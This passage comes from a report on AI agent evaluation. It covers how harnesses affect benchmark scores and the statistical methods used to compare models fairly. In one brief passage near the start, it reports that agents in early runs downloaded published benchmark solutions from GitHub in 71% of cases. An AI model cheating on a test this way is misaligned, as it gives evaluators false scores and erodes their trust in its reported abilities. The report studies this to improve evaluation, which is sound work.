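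Evidence on cheating is more direct. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and in 71% of runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published solution from GitHub. The researchers discarded these runs and cut off the network. An evaluator who saw only the later runs would have had no sign that the models would download the solution if they could. Prasad and colleagues, in the study from the first section, found much smaller changes in cheating when they switched harnesses.

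Other habits seem to depend mostly on the model. Liu and Han measured the overlap between the files an agent edited in two attempts at the same task, where 1 means exactly the same files. The average was 0.80 for a rerun, 0.79 when the harness changed and 0.74 when the model changed. A harness may therefore change how an agent reaches the relevant files more than which files it edits. This doesn't apply to clarifying questions, which depend directly on what the harness allows.

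### One neutral harness, or each vendor's own

People who want a common harness argue that models can be compared fairly only if they have the same tools, instructions and stopping rules. Those who prefer native harnesses reply that customers mostly use the vendors' own products, and that a vendor may have trained its model for its own harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the scores of models without that training varied far less. A common harness could therefore favour the models whose native harness it most resembles.

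Direct comparisons don't show that models consistently do better in their makers' own harnesses. Arjmandi tested two models in these native harnesses and in a neutral one, deepagents, using 80 private programming tasks with two attempts each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in its native harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in its native harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. For Claude, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a native advantage of 7.5 points to a disadvantage of 10. Arjmandi chose many of the tasks because the two native systems had disagreed on them in an earlier round, so the averages don't represent a typical mix of work.

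Claude's small average difference combines two large ones in opposite directions. With its native harness, Claude scored 9.0 points lower on 61 tasks from existing software projects and 23.7 points higher on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results and describes the pattern as one for a new study to test.

Shi and colleagues found that all three flagship models scored higher on 82 hard tasks in their native harnesses than in a neutral one, Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 gained 8.5 points, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.4. But these are single runs, and the gains amount to seven, four and two tasks. Terminus-2 also gives the model only a shell, without the image and web tools of the native products, so the result is better evidence against a very limited common harness than against common harnesses in general.

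The results of Li and colleagues depend on what one compares the native harness with. They report the gap to the best of four alternatives, but picking the best after seeing the scores favours the alternatives. The average of the four is a fairer comparison for someone who doesn't know in advance which one will suit the model:

| Native harness and test | Against the best alternative | Against the average alternative |
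|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude, general terminal use | +3.5 | +7.0 |
| Claude Code with Claude, professional tasks | +1.1 | +4.8 |
| Claude Code with Claude, hard command-line tasks | −7.9 | +8.3 |
| Codex with GPT, general terminal use | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| Codex with GPT, professional tasks | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| Codex with GPT, hard command-line tasks | −4.8 | +1.6 |

(Positive numbers favour the native harness.)

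Claude Code was clearly better than the average alternative harness for Claude, while OpenAI's Codex was about average for GPT. Codex also showed no advantage on general tasks in Harness-Bench, where it came fifth or sixth of seven harnesses with each of three OpenAI models. But on the 26 tasks with images or other media, it came first with two of those models and second with the third. Liu and Han found that Claude Code had at most a small advantage with a newer Claude model, Opus 5.5. It led the two other harnesses by about 2 points on 391 tasks and did not lead on the 45 hardest.

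Testers often don't have to choose between a common harness and each model's own, because they can run every model in its own harness and in several common ones. A model's native harness may also accept other vendors' models. Liu and Han ran six models from other companies in Claude Code, although they were connected through a compatibility layer that could put those models at a disadvantage.

Results for models and for complete products can differ. On the hard command-line tasks in the study by Li and colleagues, GPT led Claude by 6 points when each ran in its own vendor's harness, and by an average of 13 points across the four common harnesses.

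## Statistical adjustment of AI evaluation results, from 2024

Few testers can afford to run every model in every harness, so most leaderboards have many empty cells. Since 2024, AI researchers have borrowed statistical methods from other fields to compare models more fairly from such data. Some only improve the estimate of the noise, while others change the scores themselves, as ComBat does in genomics, and can go wrong in similar ways.

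### Paired differences and clustered errors

In 2024 most developers still printed the highest score in bold and gave no margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave formulas for calculating one, treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population of similar questions.

If two models answer the same questions, the analyst can subtract their scores question by question, which is the blocking by item described in the second section. The standard error of the difference is then:

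√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two models' scores, and *r* is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. If both standard errors are 2 points and *r* is 0.5, pairing the scores by question reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.8 points to 2.0. Without pairing, the tester would need twice as many questions to get the same precision.

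Clustering usually increases the standard error. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. For each pair of questions in the same cluster, Miller's correction multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average and adds the product to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test provides about as much information as 1,030 independent questions.

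Both formulas need few assumptions and no extra resources, and they leave the scores unchanged, so there is little reason not to use them, although they don't remove batch effects.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a single regression reproduces Miller's results for two models and extends them to any number of models. This matters for leaderboards because six models make 15 pairs, and 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference 54% of the time. Mandujano Reyes tested six open models on 1,497 shared questions and recommends accounting for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

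### Regression with terms for models and conditions

To adjust for harnesses or graders, analysts add a term for each one to the regression. For tasks that an agent passes or fails, the equation might be:

log-odds of success = average + model effect + harness effect + task effect

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 88% becomes 2 and 95% becomes 3. The same step in log-odds corresponds to fewer percentage points near 100% than near 50%. Comparing models in log-odds therefore reduces the problem from the first section, where a harness that helps two models equally appears to help the weaker one more.

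The program estimates harness effects from models that ran in several harnesses, then compares all models as if they had run in the same one. When models and harnesses overlap widely, this method uses every run, whereas a direct comparison would have to discard cells without a match.

The regression by Shi and colleagues had much less overlap, because only Terminus-2 ran models from more than one maker. In this balanced layout, the estimated effect of OpenAI's harness is the GPT models' average gain over Terminus-2, so the adjusted gap between the average GPT model and the average Claude model equals their gap in Terminus-2. The native scores help compare models within a family, but if Terminus-2 suits one family better, the regression cannot detect it.

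Mixed models, also called hierarchical models, treat questions or harnesses as samples from a larger population and estimate how much they vary. NIST's *New Report* (2026) describes the agency's guide to these methods, NIST AI 800-3, which applied them to 22 language models. The mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals than simpler methods for accuracy on all similar questions, but they require more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check against the data.

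They also show where the variation comes from. NIST's models scored about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies. On the tables, performance varied more from question to question, while on the fallacies the models were less consistent when they repeated the same question. Extra questions would therefore help more with the tables, and repeated runs would help more with the fallacies.

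The UK AI Security Institute developed similar software for expensive tests with few tasks. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES* that Miller's formulas are unreliable with fewer than about 20 or 30 results per test. Their software uses partial pooling, which pulls each estimate towards the average of related ones, much as ComBat does for genes.

Suppose a model's true scores on a family of tests average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a new test in the family, it passes 9 of 10 tasks. Ten tasks give a standard error of about 15 points, so partial pooling pulls the estimate from 90% toward the family average, to about 69%. If the model had passed 90 of 100 tasks, the estimate would be about 84%. Pooling protects against lucky results, but it would also hide a real exception, such as a safety test on which an otherwise ordinary model does unusually badly.

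Bayesian programs like this one also need priors, which are statements of how likely different values are before the data arrive. Luettgau and colleagues point out that other people can criticise priors because analysts state them openly.

However, they call two models equivalent if the narrower interval lies wholly inside the wider one, which is risky. A barely tested model with an interval from 40% to 90% would count as equivalent to a well-tested model with an interval from 70% to 75%. It is safer to require the whole interval for the difference between the models to fall within a margin that the tester fixed in advance, as Kaplan does.

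### Adjusting votes for style

To rank models from its votes, Chatbot Arena gives each one a strength and assumes that the log-odds of A beating B equal A's strength minus B's. In August 2024 the site introduced a style adjustment, which adds terms for differences in length and in formatting such as headings, lists and bold text:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + (style effect × difference in style)

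Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and A's answers are typically one unit longer. If each extra unit of length adds 0.25 in the regression, A's advantage at equal length is 0.16, and its expected share of the votes falls to 54%.

Unlike comparing wordy models with concise ones, the method removes the effect of fixed differences in quality between two models, A and B. Each model's answers vary in length, so the program can check whether A does better against B when A's answer happens to be longer.

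Length and quality can also be correlated within a single model's answers. A question may need a long answer, and voters may prefer one that covers every step. The regression still cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for what the extra text contains. The adjusted ranking therefore estimates which model would win at equal length, which is useful but isn't necessarily a measure of true quality.

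### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Models from different years have seldom taken the same tests, because developers drop a benchmark once most models score near 100%. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by giving each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

log-odds of the expected score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

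In an invented example with a slope of 1, model P scores 50% on benchmark X and model Q scores 73%, so Q is 1 unit ahead of P. On the harder benchmark Y, Q scores 27% and model R scores 50%, so R is 1 unit ahead of Q and 2 ahead of P. The method predicts that R, which was not tested on X, would score 88% on it.

This works best if one underlying ability explains most of the scores, and there is good evidence that one does. Shi and colleagues found that a single shared factor explained most of the variation across 54 benchmarks. They selected 12 of these, and each of the others ranked the systems similarly to at least one of the 12 (a correlation of at least 0.7). Such an index is therefore well suited to tracking general progress over many years.

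A capability index is less suited to explaining small gaps. In the example, R's lead over P depends entirely on Q. If Q had been trained on questions like those in X, and would otherwise have scored 62%, R's lead would shrink from 2 units to 1.5. Harnesses cause a similar problem when each developer uses its own, because the harness's effect becomes part of the model's apparent capability. If everyone runs a benchmark in the same harness, its general effect is harmless because it becomes part of the benchmark's difficulty. A capability index is also of little use for measuring behaviour such as flattery, which may not follow general ability at all.

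### How reliably agent benchmarks rank models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used hierarchical models to work out which rankings the existing data can support. They analysed 22 agent benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the collection by Shi and colleagues. The nine benchmarks supply most of the data, with 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 harnesses. (The count of models treats each reasoning setting as a separate model.)

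Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1. For ranking models on one benchmark, it is:

reliability = M / (M + TM/*t* + HM/*h* + R/(*t* × *h*))

- M is the variance between models in their average performance over all tasks and harnesses of the kind tested.
- TM is the variance from interactions between tasks and models, because some models do better on particular tasks.
- HM is the variance from interactions between harnesses and models.
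- R is the remaining variance, from chance and from combinations of task, model and harness.
- *t* is the number of tasks, and *h* is the number of harnesses in which each model runs.

All the variances are in log-odds. The general effect of a harness cancels, as it does for test days in the second section, but adding tasks does not reduce HM. If M, TM and HM are all 1 and R is 3.3, the reliability with 100 tasks in one harness is 0.49, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.50. Running 25 tasks in each of four harnesses gives a reliability of 0.76 with the same number of runs.

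For complete systems, the advantage that a model gets from its harness counts as part of what the test measures. All the remaining error terms are divided by the number of tasks, so a long enough test ranks systems reliably even if it has only two harnesses. The results for the nine benchmarks show how much this matters:

| Benchmark | Models / harnesses / pairings tested | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
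|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 / 3 / 56 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 17 / 3 / 37 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 / 2 / 25 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline | 23 / 3 / 42 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 / 2 / 26 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | 13 / 2 / 14 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | 21 / 2 / 34 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | 18 / 2 / 30 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
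| Online-Mind2Web | 13 / 2 / 23 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The reliability is the square of the expected correlation between the models' measured and true standing, so a reliability of 0.84 means a correlation of 0.92, and 0.15 means 0.38. Unlimited extra tasks would add at most about 0.10, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline.

The published figures for models appear to describe tests in one harness. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how well the rankings from one harness would agree with those from another. On GAIA this agreement averaged 0.333, almost the same as the average reliability with unlimited tasks (0.334), and the formulas give that match only if *h* is 1. If so, adding harnesses would help far more than adding tasks. With unlimited tasks, running every model in five similar harnesses instead of one would raise the reliability from 0.33 to 0.71 on GAIA and from 0.15 to 0.47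 on Online-Mind2Web.

These values are very uncertain, because two or three harnesses give only a rough idea of how much harnesses vary. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two harnesses was 0.15 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58). Most of the benchmarks also compare a general-purpose harness with one built for the benchmark, which may create larger interactions than two similar harnesses would. Reliability is also lower when the models are closely matched, even if the test itself is good.

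Pooling the nine benchmarks helps rank models across different kinds of agent work. With the same total number of tasks, projected reliability rises from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 for all nine. Hardy and colleagues calculate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

They tested their adjusted ranking against four benchmarks kept out of the analysis. Its rank correlation with them averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of scores. The adjusted ranking did better on all four, but each benchmark shared only 6 to 20 models with the leaderboard, and none of the four improvements was statistically clear on its own.

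A ranking of models can be reliable even when their scores are not, because a harder set of tasks or a worse harness lowers every model's score without changing the order. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability near zero on several. This is a serious problem for safety rules that depend on whether a model's score passes a fixed threshold.

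### When one model links two harnesses

The USACO benchmark, a set of programming contest problems, has 13 models and two harnesses but only 14 model-harness pairings, so exactly one model must have run in both harnesses. Any estimate of the difference between the harnesses depends on that model, as would any comparison of models that ran in different harnesses. The design is connected in the sense used in the second section, but only weakly, because the connection depends on one model.

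Suppose model C is the only link in an invented test:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Harness 2 score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65 | | |
| Model C | 60 | 68 | 60 |
| Model D | | 70 | 62 |

Model C scores 8 points higher in harness 2 than in harness 1, so the analyst subtracts 8 points from every harness 2 score. This lowers model D's score from 70 to 62 and ranks it below model A. But if harness 2 doesn't raise D's score, D would also have scored 70 in harness 1, and the adjustment has reversed the true order of A and D.

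Real harness effects can differ by much more than this. On the hard command-line tasks in the previous section, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.1% in OpenHands and 30.2% in PI. If Claude had been the only model run in both harnesses, an analyst would have added 26.9 points to every PI score to make it comparable with OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra's 60.3% in PI would have become 87.2%, but its actual score in OpenHands was 49.2%.

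Adding linking models reduces the error in predicting D's gain from harness 2, but only up to a point. If the gain varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, the error is 7.1 points with one linking model and 5.2 with ten. It can't fall below 5.0, however many are added, because D may still differ from the average model. As with reference models, using several linking models also lets evaluators estimate how much the gains vary.

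### When adjustment misleads

Priors can hide complete confounding. In the first section's example, each model had its own harness, but a Bayesian program will still divide the 6-point gap between a model difference and a harness difference. If the priors for both differences centre on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the program attributes 3 points to each. If the analyst expects harnesses to differ less and lowers the standard deviation for harnesses to 2 points, the program attributes 5.2 points to the models. If the analyst raises it to 10 points, the program attributes 1.2 points to the models. Collecting more conversations would not change any of these splits.

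USACO comes close to this situation. Twelve of its 13 models ran in only one harness, so the data cannot separate their general ability from a good match with that harness. Hardy and colleagues gave both kinds of variation the same prior, which by itself would put the reliability for one harness near 0.5. The estimate of 0.38 may therefore reflect the prior more than the data. They note that priors cannot supply evidence about disconnected groups and that the intervals for USACO are very wide. An analyst can expose the problem by refitting the statistical model with different priors and charting which AI models ran in which harnesses.

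Leaving interactions out of a regression is a more common mistake. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 combinations of an agent's settings on each of four scientific tasks, with five runs per combination. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it, and some interactions reversed the direction of an effect. A regression without interactions would give a single estimate for the effect of extra time, which could be wrong for most of the agents.

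The analyst can check for this by hiding a known score and predicting it from the others. In the four-cell example of the first section, the prediction for model B in harness 1 was 71 and the actual score was 66. The analyst needs reruns to judge whether such a miss is more than noise. In 42% of the combinations that Wiedmann and colleagues tested, some runs finished and others did not.

Other adjustments remove part of the behaviour that the test is meant to measure. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests. Model A refuses 80 and gives 10 harmful answers to the rest, while model B refuses 20 and gives 24 harmful answers to the rest. A is safer, because it gives harmful answers to 10% of the requests, compared with 24% for B. But if the analyst adjusts for refusals by counting only the requests that each model answered, A's rate is 50% and B's is 30%. This reverses the comparison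 because it leaves out the requests where A avoided harm by refusing. The two models may also have answered different mixes of requests, which could contribute to the reversal.

A tester can set the harness, grader and date before the model replies, but length and refusals are part of the reply, so it is less clear whether to adjust for them. To check the effect of length, testers can ask both models in a comparison for short or long answers at random and see how the votes change. If voters prefer the longer answers even when an expert finds no extra substance in them, adjusting for length is easier to defend. Publishing the rankings with and without the adjustment lets readers see how much difference it makes.

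Treating corrected scores as raw data in a later analysis can also exaggerate confidence, as happened with ComBat. Suppose every score in the single-link example comes from 500 independent tasks. An analyst who treats D's 62 as an ordinary score would calculate a standard error of 3.0 points for the gap between A and D. Noise in the 8-point correction raises the true standard error to 4.2. Even if the harness affected all models equally, a test at the 5% level using the smaller figure would find a false difference 17% of the time. The correction would also add the same error to the score of every other model from harness 2.

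The remedy is to resample the original answers many times and repeat the whole adjustment each time, or to estimate everything in one regression. Kaplan's comparison of two samples from the same model can serve as a check. The analyst enters one model under two names, one in each harness, and repeats the full analysis on many resampled sets of answers. The analysis should find a difference between the two names about 5% of the time.

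Analysts can try many adjustments and report the one they like. Four style terms that can each be included or left out, two ways to treat refusals and three choices of reference harness give 96 possible rankings. Results can also depend heavily on the estimation method. Hardy and colleagues used five methods to estimate the share of variation on GAIA due to harnesses, and the estimates ranged from 1.7% to 47.1%. Two of the methods used the same basic equation on the same scale but gave 4.1% and 47.1%, because the data covered only two harnesses, which provide little information about how harnesses vary. Choosing the method before seeing the scores prevents selective reporting, and running all the reasonable alternatives shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

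### When adjustment is sound

Adjustment is safest when conditions are assigned to models at random. Suppose a tester has 1,000 questions and gives each model a random 500. Some models will get harder questions, but a regression with a term for each question can correct for most of that difference. It can estimate the difficulty well because the models didn't influence the assignment and most questions go to several models. The same applies if a network failure deletes a few runs at random from a crossed design. It doesn't apply to runs that ended because a model was too slow, since which runs are missing then depends on the model.

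The adjustment should also leave real differences intact. Kaplan's method includes positive controls, which are cases with a known difference that the analysis ought to find. For the flattery test, a tester could add a version of a model instructed to agree with the user more often, run it under several conditions, and check that the adjusted scores still show the change.

When the data are less favourable, the analyst can report how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the single-link example, A ranks above D only if D gains more than 5 points from harness 2. C's gain of 8 points makes that plausible but far from certain. The analyst could measure D's gain directly by running D in harness 1.
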